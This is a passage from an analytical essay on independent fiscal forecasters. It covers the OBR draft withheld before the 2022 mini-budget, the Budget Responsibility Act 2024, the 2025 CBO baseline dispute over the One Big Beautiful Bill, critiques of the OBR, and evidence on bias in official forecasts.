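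Truss became prime minister on 6 September and appointed Kwarteng the same day. The OBR immediately sent him a draft forecast. Its first paragraph offered to update the forecast for any statement later that month and include his new policies, if officials told the OBR about the main ones early enough. The government replied on 7 September that it didn't want a forecast. Richard Hughes, then the OBR's chair, later told MPs that he had no discussions with Truss or Kwarteng about this before the statement (Dunton (2022), in *OBR head makes case for rule change after disastrous mini-budget*).

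On 8 September Truss announced a cap on household energy bills, and Kwarteng dismissed Sir Tom Scholar, the Treasury's permanent secretary (its most senior civil servant). Truss had campaigned against what she called Treasury "orthodoxy". The government had already refused a forecast, so Scholar's dismissal can't explain why there wasn't one. But within two days the new ministers had turned down the outside forecaster and removed the official best placed to tell them to reconsider, which gave the remaining officials good reason to be careful about objecting.

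Mel Stride, the Conservative chair of the Treasury Committee, asked Kwarteng on 20 September for an assurance that he would publish a forecast if he planned major tax changes. The Treasury declined, with a spokesperson citing "exceptional circumstances" and promising the usual two forecasts by the end of the financial year, according to the BBC's *Treasury refuses to publish UK economic forecast*. Two days later Stride complained that the Treasury was "sitting on" the forecast (Dunn, 2022, *Conservative committee chair*).

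Kwarteng's statement cancelled a planned rise in corporation tax and a new levy for health and social care. It also cut the basic rate of income tax from 20% to 19% and abolished the top rate of 45%. The energy package came on top of these tax cuts, and he expected it to cost about £60 billion over its first six months.

The Treasury published its own costings in *The Growth Plan 2022* (HM Treasury, 2022). It described them as provisional and based most of them on the OBR's March forecast, because that was the latest official one. Officials already had the September draft, which showed the economy heading for a recession. A table in the plan showed that one extra percentage point of growth every year for five years would bring in £47 billion a year in tax, almost exactly enough to pay for the tax cuts. The Treasury labelled the table purely illustrative and didn't estimate how much growth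 the plan would produce, but a reader in a hurry could easily have mistaken the illustration for a forecast.

### What the draft contained

Hughes (2023) eventually released the draft, a 21-page pre-measures forecast dated 5 September 2022. The OBR expected a year-long recession, with output falling by 2% in 2023, and expected inflation to peak at 13.5%.

Because gas prices and interest rates were moving fast, the OBR gave two sets of results. The main forecast used gas prices from late July and interest rates from mid-August, and a rougher version used prices from around the end of August. The government's two main fiscal rules at the time required that, by 2025–26, debt be falling as a share of GDP and taxes cover day-to-day spending.

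| | March 2022 forecast | September draft | Draft with end-August prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin on the debt rule | +£27.8bn | +£27.2bn | +£8.8bn |
| Margin on day-to-day spending | +£31.6bn | −£1.9bn | −£7.2bn |
| Interest rate on ten-year government debt | About 1% | About 2% | About 3% |

Kwarteng was already on course to miss one rule before he cut any taxes. The draft also contained most of the figures he needed to estimate the effect of his plans. The OBR estimated that in 2025–26 the health and social care levy would raise £17.3 billion and the corporation tax rise £19.6 billion. Without that £36.9 billion, the shortfall on day-to-day spending would grow from £7.2 billion to about £44 billion. This leaves out the income tax cuts, the energy package, interest on the extra borrowing and any growth the tax cuts might have produced. Closing the gap through growth would have required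 a great deal of it.

The calculation takes a minute, so ignorance on the Chancellor's part is a poor explanation for the mini-budget. He had the numbers, but MPs, investors and the public did not.

The draft did have serious gaps. The OBR produced it faster than usual and calculated most of the effects on the public finances itself, without running the hundreds of detailed models that departments maintain. The draft did not account for the energy package or the tax cuts. It also soon went out of date. When Hughes released it, he noted that gas prices had since fallen a long way and interest rates had risen well above what the OBR had assumed. The long recession it forecast didn't happen either.

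In HM Treasury's *Growth Plan and OBR Forecast* (2022), a letter to Stride on 10 October, Kwarteng defended keeping the draft secret by arguing that it would be inappropriate to publish preliminary analysis that left out his policies. That is a reasonable argument against publishing an old draft, but the OBR had offered to include his policies.

### Was there enough time?

On 2 October Truss told the BBC that forecasts take a while and that "we simply didn't have time to go through that process". The dates support the verdict in The Ferret's *Claim there wasn’t time for forecast alongside Growth Plan is Mostly False* (2022).

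A normal forecast takes ten weeks, as Truss said, but the OBR had been working since 29 July, eight weeks before the statement. Hughes had told the Treasury Committee in August that the OBR had produced faster forecasts six times before, and that the first draft would need at least one more round to add the latest data and the new policies. The government refused that round on 7 September, 16 days before the statement and before anyone could have known that national mourning for Queen Elizabeth II would interrupt government business.

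In a letter of 29 September to two opposition MPs, Hughes confirmed that the OBR could have produced an updated forecast that met the legal standard. Although he had warned in August that it would have less breadth and depth than usual, it would still have given MPs an independent estimate of borrowing.

The government could also have waited for a forecast. The energy package was urgent, but Truss had announced it separately on 8 September. The corporation tax rise, the most expensive item on the OBR's figures, wasn't due until April 2023, so waiting until October to cancel it would have made little difference to any company's tax bill. According to the BBC, government insiders said the main motive was to deliver Truss's campaign promises as quickly as possible.

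### How the public got to see the draft

On the day of the mini-budget, someone requested the OBR's preparatory work under freedom-of-information law, and the OBR refused. According to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Decision notice* (2023), the OBR argued that if drafts might become public, it could no longer send the Treasury market-sensitive material in its current form, and the exchange that every budget forecast depends on would become unworkable.

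The Commissioner, who enforces the law, accepted that this was a strong argument in general. But in September 2022 the OBR and the Treasury had no exchange to protect, because the OBR had sent a forecast and the Treasury had sent nothing back. He also thought the circumstances were unlikely to recur and the public interest in releasing the draft was "exceptionally weighty". On 7 July 2023 he ordered the OBR to release it, and Hughes published it on 24 July, ten months after the mini-budget.

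The OBR defended the secrecy of a forecast that the government had ignored. Its argument makes sense for a normal budget, where ministers see drafts in private before the OBR publishes the final version. The argument fails if the final version never comes, and the OBR had no rule that released it from confidentiality in that case. The forecast released under freedom-of-information law is a useful historical document, but it came much too late for anyone deciding whether to support the tax cuts. A protected forecaster needs a date after which it may publish unused work, whether or not the leader agrees.

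The Commissioner also noticed an odd incentive not to commission a forecast. Kwarteng would have had to explain his reasons to Parliament if he had commissioned one and rejected it, but he avoided this by never asking for one. A comply-or-explain rule has the same weakness whenever the leader decides whether any advice is produced.

### The crisis after the statement

Investors sold sterling and gilts (British government bonds) within hours. Selling gilts pushes up their yield, which is the interest rate the government pays on new borrowing. In the three trading days from 22 to 27 September, the yield on ten-year gilts rose from about 3.5% to about 4.5%, and the yield on thirty-year gilts rose from under 4% to about 5%.

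| Date in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 September | Sterling hits a record low of about $1.03; Kwarteng commissions an OBR forecast for 23 November |
| 28 September | The Bank of England starts buying long-dated gilts |
| 30 September | Truss and Kwarteng meet the OBR |
| 3 October | Kwarteng drops the abolition of the top tax rate |
| 10 October | Kwarteng moves the forecast to 31 October |
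| 14 October | Truss dismisses Kwarteng and restores the corporation tax rise; the Bank's purchases end |
| 17 October | Jeremy Hunt, the new Chancellor, reverses most of the remaining tax cuts |
| 20 October | Truss announces her resignation |
| 17 November | The OBR finally publishes a forecast, with Hunt's Autumn Statement |

Hunt's *Autumn Statement* (HM Treasury, 2022) said that the government had reversed nearly all the measures in the Growth Plan. That is a fair count of the measures, but the reversal was less complete in money terms because the cancelled levy was not reinstated, at a cost of roughly £17 billion a year on the OBR's September figures.

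### How much of it did the missing forecast cause?

In a letter of 29 September, quoted by Professional Adviser, Stride told Kwarteng that the missing forecast was "in some part" to blame for investors' loss of confidence. That qualification is sensible, because much else was happening at the time.

Interest rates were rising nearly everywhere. According to the draft, ten-year gilt yields rose from about 1% in March to 3% at the end of August, before Truss took office. They rose another half a point before Kwarteng's statement, so about 2.5 of the 3.5 percentage points gained between March and 27 September came before he spoke. American and German ten-year yields also rose by about a quarter of a point in the three trading days after 22 September. The specifically British part of the rise over those three days was therefore roughly three-quarters of a point, which is large for such a short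 period.

Part of the rise in British yields came from pension funds. Many had invested in gilts through funds that used borrowed money, known as liability-driven investment funds. One of these funds might put up £30 million, borrow £70 million and buy £100 million of 30-year gilts. If yields rise by one percentage point, the gilts lose about 15% of their value. The fund then has £85 million of gilts and £70 million of debt, so its own stake has halved to £15 million. To restore its original ratio of gilts to its own money, it has to sell £35 million of gilts. When many funds do this at once, gilt prices fall further and the funds have to sell again.

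The Bank of England stepped in to stop this spiral, eventually buying about £19 billion of gilts. Economists at the Bank later studied individual trades and estimated that forced selling accounted for at least half of the fall in gilt prices. On that estimate, the direct effect of the government's decisions was smaller than it appeared in the headlines, but this doesn't clear the government, because something had to push yields up quickly enough to start the selling.

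The market also had to absorb far more gilts than it had expected. On 22 September the Bank confirmed plans to shrink its gilt holdings by £80 billion over the following year. The next day the government added £62 billion to the gilts it planned to sell in 2022–23, largely to pay for the energy package.

That leaves the tax cuts and the missing forecast, which are very hard to separate because they arrived together. The Bank's economists didn't try, but earlier announcements offer a rough comparison. In March 2020, Sunak introduced the furlough scheme, which paid the wages of workers idled by the pandemic, without an up-to-date forecast. The government announced the health and social care levy without one in 2021. Truss's energy package, which the BBC thought could cost about £150 billion, had no forecast either. None of these set off a comparable crisis. The furlough scheme and the energy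 package were temporary responses to emergencies, and the levy raised taxes. A missing forecast evidently isn't enough to frighten investors unless they also dislike the policy.

The bond market's reaction in October also suggests that the missing forecast was not the main problem. Yields on 30-year bonds rose by about 0.3 percentage points on 10 October, when Kwarteng brought the forecast forward, and fell by about 0.4 points on 17 October, when Hunt reversed most of the tax cuts. The rise is weak evidence, because investors were also worried about the end of the Bank's purchases on 14 October. Still, the promise of an earlier forecast should have helped more if the lack of one had been the main problem.

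The refusal probably also made things worse by showing investors that the new government didn't want anyone to check its plans. Investors could add up the tax cuts for themselves, and outside bodies such as the Institute for Fiscal Studies soon published estimates of the debt. But the refusal, together with Scholar's dismissal, gave them a reason to expect the government to keep avoiding scrutiny.

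A published forecast might not have calmed anybody, though, because an honest one would have shown the government missing its target for day-to-day spending by tens of billions of pounds. It would have been most useful before 23 September, when Truss and Kwarteng would have had to decide whether to announce the tax cuts alongside a forecast of that shortfall. They might have gone ahead anyway, but a smaller package seems more likely.

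### The Budget Responsibility Act 2024

Hughes told MPs in November 2022 that major decisions on tax and spending should come with an up-to-date forecast except in an emergency. After winning the July 2024 election, Labour turned this principle into law with the *Budget Responsibility Act 2024*, which ministers called the "fiscal lock". The Act came into force on 15 October 2024.

The Act requires the Treasury to request an OBR forecast before a minister announces any "fiscally significant" measure to the House of Commons. If the Treasury doesn't ask, and the OBR believes the measure is significant, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee so as soon as is reasonably practicable, and prepare a report. The report must include a costing, but a full forecast is optional.

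HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility Autumn 2025* (2026) defines a measure or combination of measures as significant if it costs or saves at least 1% of GDP in any year of the forecast period, using GDP from the OBR's latest published forecast. This threshold was £28 billion in 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 3 contributions to the Budget Responsibility Act 2024 (Ministerial Extracts Only)*. Costs and savings count separately, so a chancellor can't avoid the threshold by partly offsetting a £40 billion tax cut with a £15 billion tax rise. Measures announced on different days also count together until the OBR has included them in a forecast.

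A measure is exempt if it responds to an emergency and the government intends it to end within two years. The Treasury has to explain why it considers the situation an emergency, and the OBR can produce a report anyway if it reasonably disagrees.

### Testing the law on the 2022 package

In September 2022 the latest published forecast was from March. It put GDP in 2026 at about £2,900 billion, which makes the threshold £29 billion. The table compares this threshold with the cost of the tax cuts in 2026–27, using the OBR's September estimates for the first three rows.

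| | Annual cost | Share of GDP | Over 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the levy | £17.9bn | 0.6% | No |
| Cancelling the corporation tax rise | £20.5bn | 0.7% | No |
| Both | £38.4bn | 1.3% | Yes |
| All the tax cuts | About £45bn | 1.5% | Yes |

The package would have triggered the law comfortably, but only because its threshold applies to the measures' combined total. Neither of the two big tax cuts would have reached 1% alone, so a threshold applied to each measure separately would have missed the event Parliament had in mind.

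Kwarteng couldn't have used the emergency exemption for the tax cuts, since they were permanent. The energy package would probably have qualified, despite costing £60 billion in 2022–23 (about 2.4% of GDP), because it responded to a real emergency and the cap on household bills was due to last exactly two years.

### What the law can't prevent

A chancellor can still announce a package like Kwarteng's, because the Act doesn't cancel an announcement made without a forecast or penalise the minister who makes it. Ben Zaranko of the Institute for Fiscal Studies called the lock a "rather theatrical way of promising not to do another mini-budget" (Civil Service World's *New fiscal framework becomes law as MPs back Charter for Budget Responsibility*). He has a point, but chancellors now know that they can't avoid an OBR costing by not asking for one, as Kwarteng could.

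That costing might arrive too late. The Bank of England had to intervene on the third working day after the mini-budget, and the OBR would have struggled to cost a large package by then if it had not seen the details beforehand. The Charter also requires the OBR to consult the Chancellor about the date of its report, though the OBR makes the final decision.

The Act requires the Treasury to request a forecast before the announcement, but it doesn't require the OBR to finish the forecast by then. Kwarteng commissioned a forecast on 26 September 2022 and set its publication for 23 November. If he had sent the same request on 22 September, he would arguably have complied with the new law while still announcing the tax cuts without a forecast. The OBR's duty to report on its own initiative wouldn't have applied, because it begins only when the Treasury has made no request. The Charter states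 that an OBR assessment should accompany major decisions in normal times, but only as a principle. A requirement to publish the forecast on or before the day of the announcement would be much harder to get round.

The OBR might object that such a rule would delay urgent decisions, since its forecasts take weeks. That objection would be weaker for an AI forecasting office whose system could assess a new policy within hours, and the law could reasonably require the assessment to come first. The leader's staff would still have to describe the policy to the system accurately, and in 2022 the obstacle was that ministers wouldn't share their plans.

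Smaller or slower changes can escape the law. A permanent tax cut costing 0.9% of GDP doesn't trigger it, and the running total starts again after each forecast. The law covers announcements to the Commons, so a prime minister could reveal a policy on television first, and investors could react before the duty applies. The government can also raise the threshold by amending the Charter, but it has to publish a draft at least 28 days before presenting the change to Parliament, and MPs have to approve it. That delay would have stopped Kwarteng from raising the threshold before his mini-budget, which he delivered after only 17 days in office.

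The Act also does not restrict changes to the fiscal rules. Conservative MPs proposed requiring an OBR report on the effects of any rule change, but the Commons rejected this in September 2024 (The London Economic). A chancellor who is about to miss a target can therefore change the target without triggering the lock.

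## Changing the measure or attacking the forecaster

Kwarteng avoided an OBR forecast by not asking for one. A government that has already received an unwelcome estimate can measure its policy against a different baseline or persuade people not to trust the forecaster. The Trump administration and its allies in Congress tried both in 2025 over the tax and spending law they called the One Big Beautiful Bill.

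### One law with two prices

In 2017 Congress cut individual income taxes but set most of the cuts to expire at the end of 2025, which kept the recorded cost within its budget rules. The 2025 law made most of them permanent. It also added new tax cuts and reduced spending, mainly on health care and food aid.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) raised its deficit estimates as the bill moved through Congress. It calculated that the version the House passed in May would add $2.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, before interest. Its estimate for the Senate's version was nearly $3.3 trillion, as Dillard (2025) reported in *Senate tax bill would add $3.3 trillion to U.S. deficits, CBO says*. The estimate for the final law was $3.4 trillion, because the law reduces revenue by $4.5 trillion but spending by only $1.1 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tax Law to Add $3.4 Trillion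 to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025). Interest on the extra debt brings the total to $4.1 trillion.

The CBO also costed the law on a baseline the Senate had chosen, which made the law appear to save money. House Budget Committee Democrats' *CBO Confirms the Republicans’ Big Ugly Law Explodes the Deficit* (2025) has a partisan title but reports the CBO's figures, which are a cost of $3,383 billion on the CBO's own baseline and a saving of $380 billion on the Senate's. The difference is $3,763 billion, or about $376 billion a year.

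The gap comes from what each baseline assumes about tax cuts that are due to lapse. Suppose some tax cuts reduce revenue by 380 billion a year, and government debt will reach 50 trillion in ten years if they lapse. If Congress extends them, the government collects 3.8 trillion less over the decade and, leaving out interest, debt reaches 53.8 trillion.

| Trillions | Baseline assumes the cuts lapse | Baseline assumes the cuts continue |
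|---|---|---|
| Debt in ten years on the baseline | 50.0 | 53.8 |
| Debt in ten years if Congress extends the cuts | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| Recorded cost of extending them | 3.8 | 0 |

The government borrows the same amount in both columns. The second baseline already includes the borrowing, so the extension seems to cost nothing.

### Who chose the baseline

The Senate passed the bill through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bill pass with a simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Reconciliation required the bill to stay within limits Congress had set for itself. The part containing the tax cuts could add no more than $1.5 trillion to deficits over ten years, and nothing after that.

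It easily broke the first limit when measured against the CBO's own baseline. Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee, asked the office about it, and the office replied in *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* that the tax part would add nearly $3.5 trillion.

Lindsey Graham, the committee's Republican chairman, solved this problem by adopting a baseline in which the 2017 tax cuts continued. He relied on section 312 of the Budget Act, which lets the budget committees decide which estimate counts. According to The Hill, Bill Hagerty, the Republican senator presiding, announced that the chair "must rely on determinations made by the Budget Committee". Hagerty would uphold a budgetary objection only if Graham said that the bill broke the Act.

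The Republican leader, John Thune, then raised an objection to his own party's bill, apparently to get a ruling on the record. The Congressional Record shows that the chair rejected the objection and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, appealed. The Senate upheld the ruling by 53 votes to 47, so the party that wanted the bill had in effect chosen the measure that the bill had to meet.

The CBO could not stop this, and it costed the bill on Graham's baseline as well as its own. But it stated in its letter to Merkley that the Senate's baseline included adjustments "made by the Chairman", and it put its own estimate beside the other one. Graham's choice of baseline got the bill past the Senate's rules, but journalists mostly used the CBO's own figure. Even the conservative Washington Examiner put that figure in the headline of *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits*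 (2025) and explained the baseline behind it.

A protected forecaster needs the right to publish estimates using its own baseline whenever someone makes it use another. An AI forecast of a policy's effect would need the same protection, because the result depends on what the system assumes would happen without the policy. A leader's staff could change that assumption and ask again until they liked the result, so the office should set the assumption in writing before anyone sees a forecast.

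### Was the CBO's baseline artificial?

The White House argued that Graham's baseline was the honest one. In June 2025 its budget director, Russell Vought, claimed that the House bill would reduce deficits by $1.4 trillion against a realistic baseline. That figure is the CBO's $2.4 trillion estimate of the bill's cost minus the $3.8 trillion cost of extending the tax cuts. Hardly anyone expected Congress to let taxes rise on most households in 2026, so Vought called it a gimmick to include the revenue from that increase in the baseline.

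The argument has some merit, and Democrats had used it too. In January 2013 the Obama White House said that a deal making most of President Bush's tax cuts permanent would reduce the deficit. The CBO had estimated that the deal would cost nearly $4 trillion, because it assumed that the cuts would otherwise expire, as the law then required.

Some conservatives add that the CBO's baseline doesn't follow current law consistently, and that its exceptions favour spending. They have a point. After a House hearing in November 2025, Ben Cline, a Republican congressman, asked the office to list every exception and put an amount on it. Congressional Budget Office's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) did so for the years 2026 to 2035, leaving out interest and the annual spending bills:

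| What the CBO must assume | Effect on projected deficits |
|---|---|
| Most expiring programmes that cost more than $50 million a year will continue | +$1.8 trillion |
| The government will pay pensions and transport bills in full after their trust funds run out | +$1.7 trillion |
| Expiring fuel, vehicle and air travel taxes will continue | −$0.4 trillion |
| Total | +$3.1 trillion |

Food aid for poor households accounts for $1.1 trillion of the first row. Renewing it on the same terms adds no cost relative to the baseline, while renewing an income tax cut counts at its full cost. The baseline can also treat one-off spending as permanent. After Congress passed a large infrastructure law in 2021, the CBO had to assume that similar sums would follow every year, which added $839 billion to projected spending up to 2032.

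The office replies that Congress wrote these rules in a 1985 law. When it estimates the cost of renewing a programme like food aid, it typically also gives an estimate that does not assume the programme continues. It also told Glenn Grothman, another Republican, that it would publish a second baseline without repeated emergency spending if a committee asked for one.

A worse fault of Graham's baseline is that it lets some costs go uncounted. In 2017 Congress counted the cost of the individual tax cuts only through 2025, because they were due to expire then. In 2025 the Senate used a baseline that assumed the cuts would continue. As a result, no estimate the Senate used to enforce its budget limits ever included their cost after 2025.

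A future Congress could do this again. The 2025 law includes tax breaks for tips and overtime that end after 2028 and counted as temporary even on Graham's baseline. According to American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill*, extending the law's temporary provisions would add another $858 billion to deficits by 2034. A Senate that copied Graham could extend them and record no cost. A fair rule would count the cost of each year of a policy once, either when Congress first passes the policy or when Congress extends it, and would apply to spending as well as tax cuts.

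The law's opponents were selective as well. House Budget Committee Democrats said it would cut Medicare, the health programme for older people, by half a trillion dollars. Those cuts would come from a 2010 law that automatically reduces spending when new laws add to the deficit. The Democrats assumed Congress would let the cuts happen, but it frequently cancels them, as the Republican Andrew Clyde complained in a question to the CBO.

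### Growth that depended on the other baseline

The president's Council of Economic Advisers also defended the bill by arguing that it would make the economy much bigger. In May 2025 it estimated that the House version would raise output by roughly 4% to 5% within four years. The CBO expected output to be about 0.5% higher on average over the decade.

The CBO estimated that the bill would be more expensive once its economic effects were counted. The extra output would reduce deficits by $85 billion, before interest, compared with the bill's cost of $2.4 trillion. But the office also expected the additional borrowing to raise interest rates, which would add more than $400 billion to the cost of debt the government would have had anyway.

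Even the growth the advisers estimated would probably not have paid for the final law. Suppose output averages about $36 trillion a year over the decade and the federal government collects 17% of it. If output were 4.5% higher from the first day, the government would collect an extra $2.8 trillion, less than the law's $3.4 trillion cost.

The advisers had also compared the bill with an economy in which the 2017 tax cuts lapsed. So the White House was using Graham's baseline for the cost and the CBO's for the growth. If extending the 2017 cuts counts as no change and so costs nothing, it can't add growth either, and only the new tax cuts could.

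### The charge that the CBO is partisan

Other critics attacked the people who made the estimates. On 29 May 2025 the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, told reporters that no CBO employee had donated to a Republican since 2000 and that many had donated to Democrats.

Even if that is accurate, it is weak evidence. People who donate to politicians are a small and unusual group in any office, so their donations are little guide to the views of the rest of a staff of about 270. The director who approved the estimates, Phillip Swagel, had worked for a Republican president. An analyst's vote matters only if it affects the estimates, and if it did, the office's errors should tend to favour Democratic bills.

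Republicans on the House Budget Committee questioned Swagel on 18 November 2025. None of the highlights in the committee majority's own account, *Top Moments* (2025), concerned how his staff vote. The chairman, Jodey Arrington, evidently trusted the CBO's analysis when he liked the result, since he asked Swagel to confirm its finding that the Republican law would lower health insurance premiums. Swagel confirmed the finding.

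Some of the criticism was useful. Blake Moore pointed out that the CBO had not published three baselines in one calendar year since 2019. Swagel agreed that more frequent updates would help, and said work on the tax bill had kept the office from updating its baseline since January. Arrington also asked for an independent audit, since only the CBO's accounts had been audited in 50 years. Swagel supported the idea but said it would need "the right group". He was right to be careful, because an audit by people one party had picked could easily become another way of attacking the office. The OBR's external review by van Geest, who had run a similar body abroad, is a better model.

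In his written questions, Clyde came closer to showing an error that favoured Democrats. In 2022 a Democratic Congress gave the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) billions of dollars for tax enforcement. The CBO expected this to bring in $7.1 billion by the end of the 2024 fiscal year. Clyde cited an official figure of $1.3 billion and called the gap a serious error.

The CBO replied that the $1.3 billion came only from certain campaigns against rich taxpayers, and that the IRS had never published a total. It had also lowered its own projection in February 2024, partly because the IRS was slow to hire and train auditors. These points rebut Clyde's comparison but don't show that the original estimate was right. The CBO responded sensibly to his specific complaint by saying that future estimates would allow for the hiring problems.

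### Does the OBR have too much power?

British critics of the OBR complain that an unelected body restricts what elected governments can do, but they seldom accuse it of favouring a party. Louise Haigh, a Labour MP and former transport secretary, makes the case from the left in *The OBR is throttling Britain’s economy* (2026). She doesn't want to abolish the OBR, but she objects that it judges policies over five years, so a cut to services shows up as a saving at once, while spending on young children or public health looks like a pure cost.

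Haigh is right that a five-year forecast can miss later savings. If a programme costs 1 billion a year for five years and saves 2 billion a year from year eight, a five-year forecast shows a loss of 5 billion, while a ten-year forecast shows a gain of 1 billion. Her example is Sure Start, a network of centres for families with young children, which the Institute for Fiscal Studies found had more than paid for itself in the long run. But she goes too far in claiming that only spending cuts can count as savings, because the OBR also counts revenue from tax rises.

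A longer forecast gives politicians more room for wishful thinking. Both former OBR chairs resisted lengthening the forecast in February 2026 and warned that governments could exploit the change, according to City AM's *Made to be broken?*. Elmendorf favours ten years, but he told the Treasury Committee that the CBO moved from five years to ten after American politicians found it too hard to balance the budget in five years and agreed to do it in seven.

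Governments can time their policies to exploit any target year. In *The OBR does not help control debt and deficits*, John Redwood (2026), a former Conservative cabinet minister, criticises a British tax rise that brings in a large sum in its first year and half as much in every later year. The Treasury started it in the fifth year of the forecast, so its biggest effect fell in the year that the fiscal rule tests. Redwood calls this creative accounting, which seems fair. But the government chose both the rule and the starting date, and he could spot the trick because the OBR had estimated the revenue year by year.

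Lydia Prieg, chief economist at the New Economics Foundation, a left-leaning think tank, makes a more radical proposal in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) from March. She would return the official forecast to the government and have it examined by a committee of perhaps nine experts, who would be free to disagree in public. A chancellor whose plan had some support on the committee, but not a majority, could still go ahead. She points out that economists disagree about most of the numbers that go into a forecast, and argues that choosing the middle of the published research is itself a value judgment and makes the OBR slow to change its mind.

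A chancellor could nearly always find one helpful expert among nine. If their growth forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, which is typical, the most optimistic one will be about 0.3 points above the average. In the illustrative economy described at the start, an error of that size produced 54 billion of unplanned borrowing over five years.

Her point about value judgments still holds despite this objection. Ben Clift, a political economist who has written a book about the OBR, told the same hearing that one or two people make many of the OBR's key assumptions, and that it had repeatedly expected productivity growth to return to its old rate. Ruth Curtice of the Resolution Foundation suggested expanding the OBR's committee from three members to five, which would bring in more views without letting the Chancellor choose among them.

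Simon Wren-Lewis, who helped write the standard account of fiscal councils, rejects the idea that the OBR has too much power. In a 2026 post on his blog Mainly Macro, *Fiscal watchdogs, pluralist democracy, technocracy and evidence based policy*, he notes that a government may build its budget on a more optimistic forecast if it explains why, but that none does because voters and investors would believe the OBR instead. He was replying partly to Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, who had accused the OBR of "effectively dictating to elected politicians" and was considering abolishing it. Haigh wrote two weeks later that Reform had dropped its criticism.

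Wren-Lewis is right that the OBR has influence only because people believe it, but he is a little too comfortable about the consequences. A chancellor is free to disagree with the OBR, but investors can't easily tell one who has a good reason from one who simply wants more money, so both may have to pay higher interest rates. Elmendorf defended the CBO much as Wren-Lewis defends the OBR. He recalled a senator telling a CBO director, "You are not God", and said that nobody at the office thought otherwise. The CBO had influence, he said, because people found its estimates credible.

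The Treasury Committee largely took the OBR's side in September 2026. In its summary, it told policymakers not to blame the forecaster for hard choices and rejected any fundamental change to the OBR's position or independence. It thought calls for reform often came from a desire for more money to spend. But it accepted part of Haigh's case and recommended an additional ten-year forecast, which would have no bearing on the fiscal rules. This is a good compromise, since a government could show the long-run benefits of a programme without being able to spend them in advance.

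### Telling honest criticism from an attack

On the day the committee published its report, Davies objected that "some messengers are really bad". A forecaster can be wrong or use a poor method, and a country that treated every complaint as an attack would not discover these faults.

Honest critics usually name an assumption and ask how much it changes the estimate. Cline wanted an amount for each exception in the baseline, and he got a table that anybody can check. Leavitt didn't tie her remark about donations to any particular estimate, so the CBO could not have answered it by improving a model. It is hard to see what would have satisfied her other than replacing the staff.

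A critic should also apply their preferred method when it gives an unwelcome answer. Someone who wants the baseline to assume that expiring tax cuts continue should accept the same treatment for food aid, and should count a new tax break for tips as permanent. The White House did not apply its method consistently when it used one baseline for cost and another for growth.

Timing also helps distinguish a reform from an attack. Moore's bill to require at least two baseline updates each year passed the House unanimously in the previous Congress, when nobody could know whose plans the extra updates would make look worse. An objection first raised a week after an unfavorable estimate deserves more suspicion.

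The remedy a critic chooses is often the clearest sign of the critic's intent. Haigh and Curtice want another forecast or more forecasters, which would give the public more information. Graham replaced the CBO's baseline with his own to decide whether the bill broke the rules, and Farage considered abolishing the forecaster.

The White House had an obvious motive for criticising the CBO's baseline, since it wanted a lower number, but it was right that the baseline treats expiring tax cuts and expiring programmes differently. The CBO already publishes some alternative projections. It would be harder to attack if it also published a baseline each year that treated expiring tax cuts and programmes alike, before anyone had a bill to promote.

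## Checking whether independent forecasts are better

Defenders of fiscal councils often claim that independent forecasts are less biased, are more accurate, and lead governments to make better decisions. Any one of these can be true without the others. A council might remove the optimism from a government's forecasts and still miss the next recession, or produce excellent forecasts that ministers ignore. There is moderate evidence that independence reduces bias, weaker evidence that it improves accuracy, and very little evidence that it changes decisions.

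### Bias and accuracy

Auditors can measure a forecaster's errors by subtracting each outcome from its forecast. For growth or the budget balance, a positive error means the forecast was too optimistic. The bias is the average of the errors. The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring plus and minus signs, and a forecaster with a smaller one is more accurate.

| | Errors over four years | Bias | Mean absolute error |
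|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | +1, +1, +1, +1 | +1 | 1 |
| Forecaster B | +2, −2, +1, −1 | 0 | 1.5 |

Forecaster A is more accurate, but a government that relied on A would run up more debt. If the errors are percentages of GDP, A's errors add up to 4% of GDP in unplanned borrowing, while B's cancel out. But A's errors are easy to correct once somebody notices them, by subtracting 1 from every forecast, and no such correction would help B.

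Detecting a bias can take many years. Suppose a forecaster's errors typically vary by about 2% of GDP from year to year. After ten annual forecasts, the margin of error around the average error is still more than plus or minus 1% of GDP, so an auditor could not reliably tell an honest forecaster from one who added 1% of GDP to every forecast. An AI system that answered hundreds of separate questions a year would give an auditor much more data.

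### How optimistic governments are

*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compares the official forecasts of 33 countries with what happened. *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) extends the data and focuses on 17 European countries. The table shows the average bias reported in these papers.

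| Average over-optimism | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget balance, 33 countries (% of GDP) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Budget balance, 17 European countries (% of GDP) | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Growth, 33 countries (percentage points) | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Even an ideal forecaster would make bigger errors about more distant years, but the forecasts should be too optimistic about as often as they are too pessimistic. Frankel suggests that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. The financial crisis of 2007–09 explains some of the bias, since it made nearly every earlier forecast look too optimistic. But it can't explain all of the bias, because European budget forecasts were generally too optimistic before the crisis as well.

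The bias was worst in booms. In Europe, when output was 1% above its trend, the budget forecast for three years later was too optimistic by a further 1.9% of GDP. Governments seem to have treated good years as normal, which gave them no reason to save.

American and British budget forecasts were too optimistic by about 3% of GDP three years ahead. That was roughly the size of the two countries' average deficits, so both governments in effect kept predicting that their deficits would disappear. The British forecasts came from the Treasury before the OBR existed. But the CBO published rival forecasts throughout the American sample and the White House's were still badly biased, so a rival forecaster evidently doesn't force a government to be realistic.

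A government does not always need an independent forecaster to avoid overly optimistic forecasts. Official budget forecasts in Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic on average. Frankel reports that Canada's government may have been cautious to reduce the risk of missing its balanced-budget target. A finance ministry that fears missing a target may build in a margin without outside pressure.

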